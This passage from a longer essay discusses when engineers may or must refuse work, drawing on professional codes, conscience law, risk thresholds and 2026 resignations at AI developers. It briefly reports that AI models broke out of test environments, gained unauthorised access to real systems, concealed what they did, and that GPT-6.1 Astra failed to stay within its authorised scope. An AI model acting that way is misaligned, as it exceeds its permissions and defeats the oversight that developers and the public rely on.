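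The society's ethics board has applied the code to refusals since the 1960s. In a 1961 case, engineers objected to a commercial product's redesign that raised no question of safety, and the board ruled that the decision belonged to management. In 1965 it ruled that engineers were justified in refusing to work on a product they believed was unsafe, though it acknowledged that they would probably lose their jobs. Under these rulings, an engineer may refuse to work on a design because it is dangerous, but not merely because it is shoddy.

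In 1982 the board considered a harder case, in which an engineer at a defence contractor complained that a subcontractor's work would cause excessive costs and delays. Management rejected his advice, but he kept pressing. The board held that he had no duty to continue or to report the matter outside the company, because his complaint concerned wasted public money and not public safety. It also held that he had an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience.

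The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, is closer to AI work. Under the 2018 version, members should avoid harm, which includes the unjustified disclosure of information, and report any signs of risk. A separate principle covers respect for privacy. A loss of privacy can therefore count against a project even when nobody is physically injured.

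Unlike the illegality test, both codes cover projects that are lawful but harmful, but they are vague. If harm to "welfare" means anything that makes people's lives worse, an engineer can object to almost any policy she dislikes, but if "welfare" means little more than safety, she cannot object to surveillance until someone gets hurt. "The public" is also unclear in military work, since weapons are meant to endanger people, and many members of the engineers' society have built them without breaching its code. For a targeting system, the code is best read as protecting bystanders and the soldiers who rely on the system, though it gives little guidance on whether the war is just.

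Neither code guarantees anyone's job. Many people who build AI belong to neither society, and a member who violates a code risks a reprimand or expulsion, not a lawsuit. But under the *Pierce* judgment, a professional code can express public policy, so a code may have legal force in New Jersey even though a professional society cannot make law. The codes also do not specify how likely a danger must be, which matters most when the feared harm has never happened before.

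### Sincere conviction

An objection meets the conviction test if the objector seriously believes the work is wrong, even if others disagree. Article 4 of Germany's constitution declares freedom of conscience inviolable and contains no provision that lets ordinary statutes restrict it. But Witschen points out in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit* that German courts have seldom applied the right outside cases of military service.

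One exception is a decision of the Federal Labour Court of 24 May 1989. Kort (1990) discusses it in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989* as a case about conscience and protection from dismissal. By the usual account, a drug company dismissed doctors doing research for it after they refused to go on developing a treatment for nausea. They had learned that company papers mentioned a possible use in nuclear war. The drug might keep soldiers with radiation sickness fighting for longer by stopping their vomiting, and the doctors feared that such a drug would make nuclear war look more manageable.

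The court is generally understood to have held that a decision of conscience is any serious moral decision that a person experiences as binding. Judges could ask the doctors to explain their conflict, but could not ask whether the doctors were right. The employer had to take that conflict into account when assigning work. Relevant factors included whether the doctors should have foreseen the problem when they signed their contracts, how badly the employer needed them on this project, and whether more such conflicts were likely. The employer could still dismiss them if it had no other suitable work for them.

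In both *Pierce* and the German case, doctors refused to develop a drug that most patients would have been glad to have. The American court demanded a public standard and gave no weight to private conscience, while the German court gave conscience weight but did not guarantee the job. The practical difference may be smaller than the legal one, because Ortho offered Pierce other projects at the same salary, which is roughly what the German approach requires of an employer. However, Pierce believed that Ortho also meant to hold her back for having objected.

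The conscience clause in Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 exempts people with a conscientious objection from any duty to participate in an abortion, unless it is needed to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that two Glasgow midwives could not use the clause to avoid supervising other staff, because "participate" covered only hands-on involvement. A clause for AI companies with the same wording might protect an engineer who adapts a model for an army but not the one who trained it.

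Some philosophers would abolish conscience clauses. Garcia lists Julian Savulescu and Udo Schuklenk among those who think authorities should never accommodate acts of conscience. They argue mainly that doctors choose their profession freely and have a monopoly over certain treatments, so a patient's access should not depend on the private beliefs of whoever is on duty. They add that nobody can reliably test whether an objector is sincere. Garcia also describes two other positions, that authorities should always accommodate acts of conscience and that they should do so only under certain conditions.

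The argument about patients is strong when an objector's refusal could keep someone from a service they need, as when an engineer will not repair a fertility clinic's software because he disapproves of the treatment. It is much weaker for most refusals in AI companies, since an army with several suppliers can turn to another one more easily than a patient in a small town can find another clinic. The argument about sincerity applies everywhere. A conviction test also protects people whose convictions are bad. If it covers an engineer who will not build a tool for watching residents, it must also cover a colleague who refuses to add privacy safeguards because he believes they shelter criminals. The test can reasonably help an employer decide whom to try to move to other work, but it can't show that a refusal is right.

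### Objecting to one war or one contract

Most objectors at AI companies accept some military or government work but reject a particular contract. American conscription law did not recognise such selective objections. In *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, which concerned the boxer Muhammad Ali, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a conscientious objector had to oppose war in any form, base that opposition on religious training and belief, and be sincere.

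Two men challenged the first of these requirements in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). Guy Gillette said he would fight to defend the country or to keep the peace for the United Nations, but not in Vietnam. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, had been taught to distinguish just wars from unjust ones, and decided after his infantry training that the war in Vietnam was unjust. Nobody questioned that either man was sincere, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against both.

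The court's main reason was fairness. Objections to a particular war can rest on "a virtually limitless variety of beliefs", many of them political, and the facts behind them can change from month to month. A draft board would have to decide which beliefs were good enough. The court feared that of two men with the same objection, the one who was "more articulate, better educated, or better counseled" would be exempted. It observed that sincerity "can bear only so much adjudicative weight". It also thought that exemptions might weaken the resolve of men who shared the objector's doubts but went to war because they felt bound by a democratic decision.

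The court in *Gillette* said that Congress could reasonably have exempted selective objectors too. It did not say that selective objection was less conscientious, and it declined to hold that the government has a general interest in suppressing individual refusals. The ruling therefore does not prevent a legislature or company from letting people object to a single contract.

Some of the court's worries apply to AI companies. An objection to a contract often depends on disputed facts and changes with them, as Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons does. A manager judging fifty different objections may favour staff who write well or are hard to replace. Colleagues who dislike the contract but do the work may resent those who refuse.

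The cases differ in other respects. A draft board that excused one man had to send another, who might die, whereas a manager who excuses an engineer gives someone else more work. Gillette and Negre also asked to be excused from all military duties, and the court complained that they had not explained why objecting to one war should excuse a man from operations only remotely connected with it. An engineer who rejects one contract usually asks for much less, because she offers to do everything else. Her request is harder to grant if she works on a general-purpose model that goes to every customer, because it may be impossible to separate the contract from the rest of her job.

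A rule that recognized only people who object to everything would also make little sense in a private company. A pacifist can be conscripted, but someone who opposes all AI would never have applied to an AI developer. The nearest equivalent to the pacifist is an engineer who opposes all military work. Managers can accommodate her more easily than a colleague who rejects only one contract, because they know in advance which assignments to keep from her. Her objection is not necessarily better founded, though, since her colleague may have read the contract more carefully.

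### Being free to refuse and being bound to refuse

An engineer with a moral right to refuse work may decline it, while one with a moral duty to refuse must decline it. Neither guarantees that the law will protect her job, as Pierce's case shows.

Most of the rules above create a right to refuse but not a duty to. California's section does not require anyone to refuse, although the law the employer wants to break may also apply to the employee. An accountant who falsifies records on instructions, for example, can go to prison. The New Jersey act likewise protects people who object but does not penalize those who stay silent. A soldier, by contrast, commits a crime if he carries out a manifestly unlawful order. Professional codes can also create a duty to refuse an employer's request, and the judges in *Pierce* gave this as their reason for protecting professionals who do so.

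A duty to refuse should require a graver or clearer wrong than a right to refuse does. A person who refuses can lose her income or her visa, and others should not blame her for avoiding that loss when the wrong is slight or doubtful. This excuse weakens as the wrong gets worse, and nobody may help to round up innocent people in order to keep a salary. Similarly, in criminal law, a soldier who kills prisoners because someone is holding a gun to his head may have a defence of duress, but one who fears losing a promotion does not.

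Objectors seldom see themselves as merely free to refuse. Many say that they could not have done otherwise, and Thomas Aquinas held that even a mistaken conscience binds the person who has it. Garcia holds that other duties, including a duty not to undermine the social order, can outweigh the duty to obey conscience. He accepts the paradox that a person may sometimes have to act against what she thinks is right. An objector's colleagues can respect her conviction without sharing it, and they have no reason to conclude that they must also refuse unless the arguments that persuaded her persuade them too.

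### An order to profile a city's residents

Suppose an AI developer takes a contract to adapt its model for a police force in an American city of 800,000 people. The system will combine phone-location records bought from data brokers, images from number-plate cameras and public social-media posts, and score every resident on how likely they are to commit a violent crime. The developer's lawyers have concluded, correctly, that no law forbids this. A manager asks an engineer to write the software that matches each record to a person. The engineer objects that the police are treating everyone as a suspect.

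| Test | May she refuse? | Must she refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegality | No, because the profiling is lawful | No |
| Manifest wrong | Not on this ground, because reasonable people disagree about such systems | No |
| Clear public policy | Perhaps, if she can name a specific public standard | No, because the rule protects refusal without demanding it |
| Danger to the public | Yes, if unjustified loss of privacy counts as harm; doubtful if only safety does | Only if the danger is serious enough |
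| Sincere conviction | Yes, if she seriously believes the work is wrong | She will think so, but others need not |

The illegality test could protect her for a reason unrelated to her objection. Some cities require the council to approve new surveillance technology in public. If this city has such a rule and the police ignored it, the project is unlawful, and she could refuse to work on it because California's section covers local rules. She would lose that protection once the council approved the project, although the residents would be under the same surveillance as before.

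Under the public-policy test, she could cite the California constitution if she worked there, because it lists privacy as an inalienable right. The developer would answer that public policy supports the programme because elected officials have funded it. That answer is strong if the legislature debated mass profiling and voted for it, but weak if the legislature merely failed to forbid it, because then no public body has decided that the practice is acceptable. The New Jersey standard would help her more than California's section, because she would need only a reasonable belief that the profiling conflicted with a clear policy, though a judge would still have to identify that policy.

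The manager also has a moral case. The scores might help police prevent murders, and the people most at risk may want the system more than a well-paid engineer does. Officers already use cameras and public posts. If the model makes mistakes, the police can test and correct it, and voters can vote out the mayor who bought it. The manager could also appeal to democratic authority, as defenders of military contracts do.

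These points do not show that she has to build the system, since declining work does not obstruct an elected government. Profiling a whole population without grounds for suspicion is a serious matter even when lawful. She may therefore decline the assignment, provided she knows what the contract says and tells her manager why. She is not obliged to refuse, given the facts so far.

Different facts could create that duty. If officers use the scores only to decide where to put street lights, an error does little harm. If a high score leads to a search of someone's home, she should at least refuse to continue until she has evidence of how often the scores are wrong. If she learns that the police intend to pick out followers of one religion and detain them without trial, she must stop, even if the law allows it. A colleague who has seen only a specification for matching names and addresses does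 not yet have the same duty, but he will once she tells him what the police intend.

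## How great a risk must be

The engineer asked to profile a city's residents knew what her software would do. Someone who fears that a model will escape control, or help a stranger make a weapon, cannot know whether anything bad will happen. If nothing does, people may later think a reasonable refusal was foolish or a reckless release was wise. Rawls held that conscripts may refuse to serve when they are likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust commands, but he didn't say how likely that must be. An engineer who wants more guidance can choose among three rules.

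### Expected harm, fixed levels and reasonable acceptance

The simplest rule is that a researcher should refuse work when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of 500 deaths counts the same as five certain deaths. Under this rule she can weigh everything she knows, including the good a model might do. But the rule takes no account of who bears the risk and who profits from it. It also allows a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to outweigh almost anything else, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well.

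Many people believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they do. They can't refuse everything that might involve such an act, because anyone who drives to work might kill a child. But they can refuse when the chance of a grave wrong passes a fixed level, such as 1 per cent. A manager cannot then persuade an engineer to exceed that limit by promising larger benefits. However, the rule also ignores the size of the harm. It would let her work on a system with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing a million people, but not on one with a 1.1 per cent chance of killing one person.

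An engineer can also ask whether the people exposed to the risk could reasonably accept it. This test draws on the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A patient may accept a 2 per cent chance of dying in a heart operation because she would probably die without it. Her neighbour could not reasonably accept the same chance of dying from an experiment in the laboratory next door. But an AI system may put billions of people at risk, and the engineer cannot ask them, so she has to judge what they could reasonably accept.

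### Small risks that add up

Fixed levels have a further fault, which Smith and Jackson illustrate in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him defends the ten if he is causing the avalanche on purpose, but it kills an innocent man if he has no idea what he is doing.

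Suppose the rule permits shooting the skier when the chance that he is innocent is below 5 per cent, and that chance is 4 per cent. A second skier, on another slope, threatens ten other people and is also 4 per cent likely to be innocent. The rule permits each shot but forbids shooting both men, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is almost 8 per cent. It seems absurd that someone may do each of two things but not both, when neither affects the other.

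AI staff face the same problem over a career. Suppose an engineer refuses to work on any release with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a grave wrong. Her limit would allow her to work on ten releases that each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one of them causes a grave wrong is about 4.9 per cent.

She could apply the limit to all ten releases together, but then it is hard to say which other releases to include. If she counts every release by every developer, almost any job in the industry will exceed the limit. Counting past releases is also odd, because once nine have gone safely, their risk is over, and the tenth is no more dangerous than the first was.

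A better solution is to set a limit on total risk when she takes the job and divide it among the work she expects to do. If she expects ten releases and her total limit is 1 per cent, she would accept about 0.1 per cent for each. This also stops a manager from getting her to accept a dangerous project by splitting it into stages. The expected-harm rule does not need this correction, because ten releases with five expected deaths each add up to 50 expected deaths, and their benefits add up in the same way.

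### A release with a one-in-a-thousand danger

Suppose releasing a model adds a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. The model would also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research. The table shows what the developer should do under the expected-harm rule if either the danger or the benefit were ten times larger or smaller.

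| Chance of the accident | Expected deaths | If the model would save 500 lives | If the model would save 5,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | Release | Release |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Do not release | Release |
| 1% | 10,000 | Do not release | Do not release |

Two careful people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold can therefore reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about morality. Under a fixed risk threshold, the last two columns don't affect the verdict. A threshold of 0.5 per cent rules out only the release in the bottom row, whatever the benefit.

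Under the reasonable-acceptance rule, whether a risk is acceptable depends on who would die. If the accident could strike anyone among the world's 8 billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths gives each person a 1 in 8 million chance of dying. Many would accept that in return for better medicine. If all the deaths would be in one city of 10 million, each resident's chance is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000, but the residents could fairly object if most of the benefit went elsewhere.

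An engineer at the company can decide only whether to keep working there, not whether it releases the model. Under the expected-harm rule, she should therefore compare what resigning and staying would achieve. Take the case in which the danger is 0.1 per cent and the model would save 500 lives. Suppose a delay would let testers remove the danger completely, but the model would then save 200 fewer lives. The delay would save 800 lives on balance. If she stays, she has a 2 per cent chance of persuading her managers to add a safeguard that halves the danger, which would save 10 lives on average.

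| Chance that her resignation causes the delay | Expected lives saved if she resigns | Expected lives saved if she stays | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 10 | Resign |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | Stay |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 10 | Stay |

A greater danger barely changes this comparison. If the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, a resignation with a 1 per cent chance of causing the delay is worth 98 lives, and staying is worth 100. A greater danger also makes influence inside the company more valuable, though people often treat it as a reason to leave.

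She should not try to cause the delay if the risk is as low as 0.01 per cent, because the delay would prevent 100 expected deaths but lead to 200 others. She also should not try at 0.1 per cent if the model would save 5,000 people and 2,000 of those people would die because of the delay.

Declining a single task may let her pursue both courses, because she stays at the company and can keep arguing. If she is certain that the release will go ahead on time whatever she does, the expected-harm rule gives her no reason to refuse. The other two rules may still give her one, if it is wrong to help impose such a risk even when someone else would do the work.

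Robert O'Callahan made an informal version of this comparison before he resigned from Google DeepMind in September 2026. He improved tools for designing computer chips, and his team was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. He thought AI was already progressing too fast. According to Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026), he reasoned that slowing down his own work would have a minimal but nonzero effect, because some of his skills are uncommon. He had considered trying to influence events from inside, but that did not seem likely to have a significant effect, and he could also have some influence from outside.

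He also looked for a narrower form of refusal but found it "practically impossible" to move to another Google project that would not help speed up AI, according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*. With little influence to lose and no suitable transfer, he had less reason to stay than the engineer in the example.

### How far to trust one's own estimate

The example gives the engineer a probability, but a real engineer would have to estimate one. No accident of this kind has ever happened, so she could not base her estimate on past accidents. She would have to rely on tests of existing models and arguments about future ones.

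凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) summarises O'Callahan's blog post, in which he concluded that the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was probably high enough to make pursuing it in the near future inherently irresponsible. He gave no figure for the risk and denied that disaster was certain, but he thought a real but uncertain risk was alarming in itself.

The true risk may be lower than feared as well as higher, so uncertainty does not automatically support caution. But when estimates differ by factors of ten, the highest ones have the most effect on the average. An engineer who thinks that 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent are equally plausible should use their average, 0.37 per cent, rather than the middle figure. In the example, this raises the expected deaths from 1,000 to 3,700.

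The same averaging gives wild guesses too much influence. If a colleague adds an estimate of 50 per cent and she gives it the same weight as the others, the average rises to nearly 13 per cent. She therefore has to ask what evidence supports each estimate and how well the person has judged such things before.

When an employee is alarmed and her colleagues are calm, their calm is some evidence that she is wrong. It is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they have all read the same test results and may own shares in the company. People who thought the work too dangerous may also have turned down the job or already left. But she may enjoy feeling that the fate of the world depends on her, and fear can spread through an office as easily as complacency. She should be most willing to trust her own judgement when she has seen something the others have not, such as a failed test.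 She should show it to them before acting on it, because they may change their minds or explain why it matters less than she thinks.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each follows her own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, because the person who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the benefits, and the others’ doubts do not stop her.

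*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The curse also applies to refusals if any one employee can stop a release. Suppose 100 staff each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 87 per cent, so objections would block most safe models. The figure would be lower in practice, because colleagues discuss their doubts and tend to make the same mistakes. If all 100 always agreed, it would be 2 per cent.

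A company could require several objectors before it stops a release. If it requires five, the chance of wrongly stopping a safe model falls to about 5 per cent, but the company would miss more real dangers. Suppose a fault is so hard to see that each employee has only a 3 per cent chance of recognising it. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one employee will recognise it, but only an 18 per cent chance that at least five will. The company therefore has good reason to investigate a single objection, even if it needs more than one to cancel the release.

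Few employees can block a release. If an engineer wrongly refuses to train a model, her manager gives the work to someone else and the model may arrive a week late. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a much better argument against giving every employee a veto than against letting each decline the work. It matters most for people whose approval a release needs and for specialists the company cannot replace.

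Developers are also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because any one of them can release a dangerous model that affects everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. The most optimistic company therefore makes the decision for all of them. An employee there who refuses to help makes the release less likely, although her refusal will seldom be enough to stop it.

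Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. For a safety tester with the power to block a release, this could mean giving weight to what her colleagues conclude from the same evidence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has mostly turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The objection is fair, though people may be more likely to remember lone dissenters who were right than those who were wrong. The past record is also less reassuring about new technologies, where one mistake could do more harm than many successes would repair.

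### What staff could know in 2026

An engineer can use developers' published standards for dangerous models as well as her own estimate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. The framework calls for safeguards before the release of a model at either level, and also during the development of a "Critical" one.

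In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, with the most powerful cyber abilities restricted. The release was consistent with the threshold, because the levels describe what a model could do if someone misused it or it went wrong, not how likely that is. Reaching a level triggers safeguards but does not by itself forbid a release.

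An engineer who objects merely because a model has crossed a threshold has a weak case if the safeguards work. She has a strong case if the company releases the model without the safeguards its own policy requires. Her managers have already accepted that standard, so she doesn't need to persuade anyone that her risk estimate is better than theirs. But a company can change its standards, as Google did with its AI Principles. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its safety policy, which no longer commits the company to pause development when safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

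Staff could also read about failures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Such reports are better evidence than speculation because they show that controls failed in practice, but they do not show how likely a much larger disaster is.

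Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that Josh Engels, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind, thought the incidents were not especially dangerous in isolation. They worried him because developers want to use AI models to build more capable successors. A developer has little reason to trust a model with that work if it already conceals what it does.

Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models in August and again in September. Reuters reported later in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

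An employee could cite these decisions as a reason to leave, because the company had built something it could not yet control, or as a reason to stay, because managers were willing to give up time and revenue. The shelved release is more reassuring than the pause, because the company's own tests found the problem before the public had the model. The pause followed harm to an outside organisation, so it shows only that managers respond after a safeguard has failed.

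### Coxon, Hubinger and the race

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post dated 9 September 2026, which The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reproduces. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

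Coxon feared AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and thought matters could be out of control by the end of 2027. He told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to win would lead a company to cut corners later.

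Like Rawls's conscript, Coxon refused because of what he expected to happen. A prediction is harder to check than a complaint about something a company has done, but a researcher who waits for proof may have helped build the dangerous system by then. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. That sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that his forecast was right.

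Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. He replied publicly that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Mint reports that Anthropic has said it is taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

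Coxon and Hubinger agreed that the danger was grave. If there is a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying, each person on Earth has a 1 in 10 chance of being killed. Someone with a fatal disease might accept that risk for a possible cure, but most healthy people could not reasonably accept it, and nobody has asked them. Coxon similarly called the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from "a private company's Slack", its internal messaging service.

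Yet a rule that condemns the race does not require every employee to leave. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer, and the people exposed to the danger might well want Hubinger to continue. His presence could still do harm if it reassured the public while Anthropic went on racing. Whether he is right to stay depends on whether his research reduces the danger more than it adds to it by helping the company build dangerous systems sooner.

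Anthropic's case for racing deserves the same scrutiny. The company argues that if it stopped alone, its rivals would continue and a less careful company might take the lead. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it about the others, and Coxon warned that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

It is a better argument for laboratories to slow down together. Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown a few days after Coxon left, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought each laboratory had the responsibility and the incentive to set a suitable pace. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and said people who called for a slowdown were helping competitors such as China, Infobae reports. An employee who agrees with Zuckerberg or Trump about the danger has no reason to refuse on this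 ground.

Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind chose to leave. Bilal Chughtai feared that humanity was running out of time to prevent a catastrophe, and said his next role would help more people work on the problem. Engels enjoyed his job and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but went to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Free Press Journal, he thought the chance of serious harm within five years was real but hard to quantify. Both kept working on safety, so people who care about it do not have to stay at a developer. But outside evaluators usually depend on developers for access, and may see a problem months later than staff would.

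### Andreas Kirsch and weak oversight

Andreas Kirsch left Google DeepMind in October, arguing that current models were "not robust enough" for military and classified work, according to Financial Express. He also told the BBC that Google seemed to have little ability to see how the Pentagon was using its AI, IBTimes UK reports. Neither reason required an estimate of the chance of disaster.

An initial estimate of a model's risk is more dangerous to rely on when oversight is weak. A developer that releases a model to the public can watch for failures, correct them and withdraw the model if it is worse than expected. If the developer cannot see how a customer uses the model, an error in the estimate may go uncorrected. An engineer can therefore have good reason to refuse to deploy a model in secret even if she would help release the same model to the public.

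Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports Google's answer that it reviews such contracts under its own policies. A colleague who stayed could add that the Pentagon can test the model itself, and that its own soldiers will suffer if the model fails. That is a good answer if the Pentagon tests carefully. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has questioned whether rapid deployment was compromising rigorous testing. Emil Michael defended the Pentagon's pace, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

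According to Paul, Kirsch also said that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety because their contracts forbade them to criticise the company in public. Google denies that staff cannot raise concerns safely. The dispute matters to an engineer judging a risk, because her colleagues' silence is some evidence that the danger is small if they feel free to speak, but very little evidence if they are afraid.

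## Binary or graded thresholds

An engineer who has judged how grave and how likely a wrong is must still decide what to do about her work. Under a binary threshold, refusing is justified only if the injustice or risk exceeds a set level. Under a graded threshold, greater injustice or risk strengthens the justification for refusing, or justifies a stronger response. People who disagree about whether a binary or graded threshold is better are often answering different questions.

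### Reasons, verdicts, responses and protection

The law can consistently set a single limit on a danger that increases by degrees and grade the penalties for exceeding it. A car becomes more dangerous as it goes faster, and there is no particular speed at which it suddenly stops being safe, but the law still sets a speed limit that a driver either breaks or does not. In many countries, the penalty then depends on how far over the limit the driver was.

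Refusal also involves several things that may or may not come in degrees:

| Question | Answer with one line | Answer by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Do the reasons to refuse come in degrees? | A project either gives a reason to refuse or gives none | A graver or likelier wrong gives a stronger reason |
| Does the verdict? | Refusing is justified or unjustified | Refusing is more or less justified |
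| Should the response? | Do the work or leave | Object, decline a task, transfer or resign |
| Should the protection? | The employer may dismiss the objector or may not | The employer owes more to objectors with better claims |

Almost everyone accepts that reasons for objecting vary in strength. The verdict can still be all-or-nothing, as when a jury weighs strong and weak evidence and then finds a defendant guilty or not guilty. Even then, the response can vary, and someone who is sure that a project is wrong may still have to choose between declining one task and leaving the company. Whatever philosophers conclude about the verdict, a court has to rule on whether a dismissal was lawful, but it can vary the compensation.

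Rawls thought that precise principles for deciding actual cases were "clearly out of the question", and that a useful theory identifies the relevant considerations and helps people weigh them. He placed dissent on a range from legal demonstrations and test cases to organised resistance. He also thought that a society should tolerate a moral outlook to the extent that it can have an equal place in a just system of liberty, which makes protection a matter of degree.

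### Why fix a line in advance

A researcher who uses a binary threshold can set it before anyone puts pressure on her. If she weighs each project afresh, she does so when a bonus, a deadline or a manager she likes gives her a reason to reach the convenient answer. A binary threshold also means she doesn't have to win an argument against someone who knows the contract better and has had longer to prepare.

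Other people can also see a clear line and adopt it. Anthropic had publicly refused two uses of its model, so staff at Google and OpenAI could ask their own companies to refuse the same two. They could not have copied a private judgement that the Pentagon's terms were fairly bad on balance. In Granovetter's model of joint refusals, a shared line would help each engineer predict when the others will act.

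However, employees who copy someone else's line may ask for less than they want. A footnote to the letter that Google staff sent to Jeff Dean said that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world. They limited their request to Americans because they thought it would be more likely to succeed. Alex Turner, who wrote the letter, later regretted giving up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

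A binary threshold may also require less information than a graded one. To weigh a contract's benefits against its harms, staff have to know what the customer will do with the model, and in classified work they will not find out. It is simpler to check whether the contract contains a binding ban on autonomous weapons, but staff must be able to read the contract, and most Google employees could not.

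Finally, a fixed line makes excuses easier to recognise. An engineer can make almost any project look acceptable by saying that it is only a prototype, that an officer will check the output, and that a rival would do worse. If she has promised herself never to falsify a safety report, she can notice that none of these excuses changes whether she is about to falsify one.

### Why respond by degrees

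A binary threshold does not reflect most differences in the size of wrongs. If one developer sells a police force software that wrongly sends officers to ten homes a year, and another sells software that wrongly sends them to ten thousand, both projects get the same verdict as long as both are above the threshold. Two projects that hardly differ can also get opposite verdicts because they fall just either side of it.

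A binary rule can also leave an employee with no way to respond to moderate wrongs. If her only choices are full cooperation and resignation, she will usually cooperate, because few people give up a salary over a doubtful data source. She risks much less by objecting in writing, and that may be enough to get the source replaced. Managers who know that their staff object only past one threshold can also take every project just short of it without losing anyone.

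Woodgate and Day, in *The Tech We Won't Build*, summarise a discussion among data scientists about Laura Nolan, who left Google in 2018 over Project Maven. The participants asked whether there were clear thresholds for technology they would refuse to build. They thought it important to distinguish the point at which developers should halt a project from the point at which they should start reducing its harms, and they were inclined to halt a project when failure was both likely and very serious. This view implies two thresholds, with harm reduction as the milder response between them.

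### Alexander on arbitrary thresholds

Philosophers have argued about arbitrary lines mainly in connection with killing and torture. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best results. An absolutist deontologist would forbid torturing an innocent person even to save a million people from a hidden bomb. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, would forbid the torture if it saved only two people but allow it if it saved some much larger number.

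Larry Alexander criticised Moore's view in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the main difficulty is explaining why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Alexander also found strange results just below the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 and the bomb threatens 999 people, nobody may torture the innocent person, so all 999 die. But if someone drags one more bystander into the danger zone, the torture becomes permissible and everyone in the zone survives.

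People can get around company rules in similar ways. If a developer requires an outside review of any system that monitors more than 100,000 people, a sales team can avoid the review by selling two systems that monitor 99,000 people each.

An objector wants to know when a wrong is bad enough to justify refusing, whereas the question about torture is when the benefits are large enough to justify a wrong. But she faces the same difficulty if she says she would refuse at one level of injustice and not at a slightly lower one.

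Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume that Heidi Hurd edited. He took Alexander's complaint to be that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added to a theory only to escape counterexamples. Moore answers that the same principle, that the most stringent obligation prevails, applies on both sides of a threshold. The duty not to torture stays constant, while the duty to save people grows with their number, and the threshold is the point where the second duty overtakes the first.

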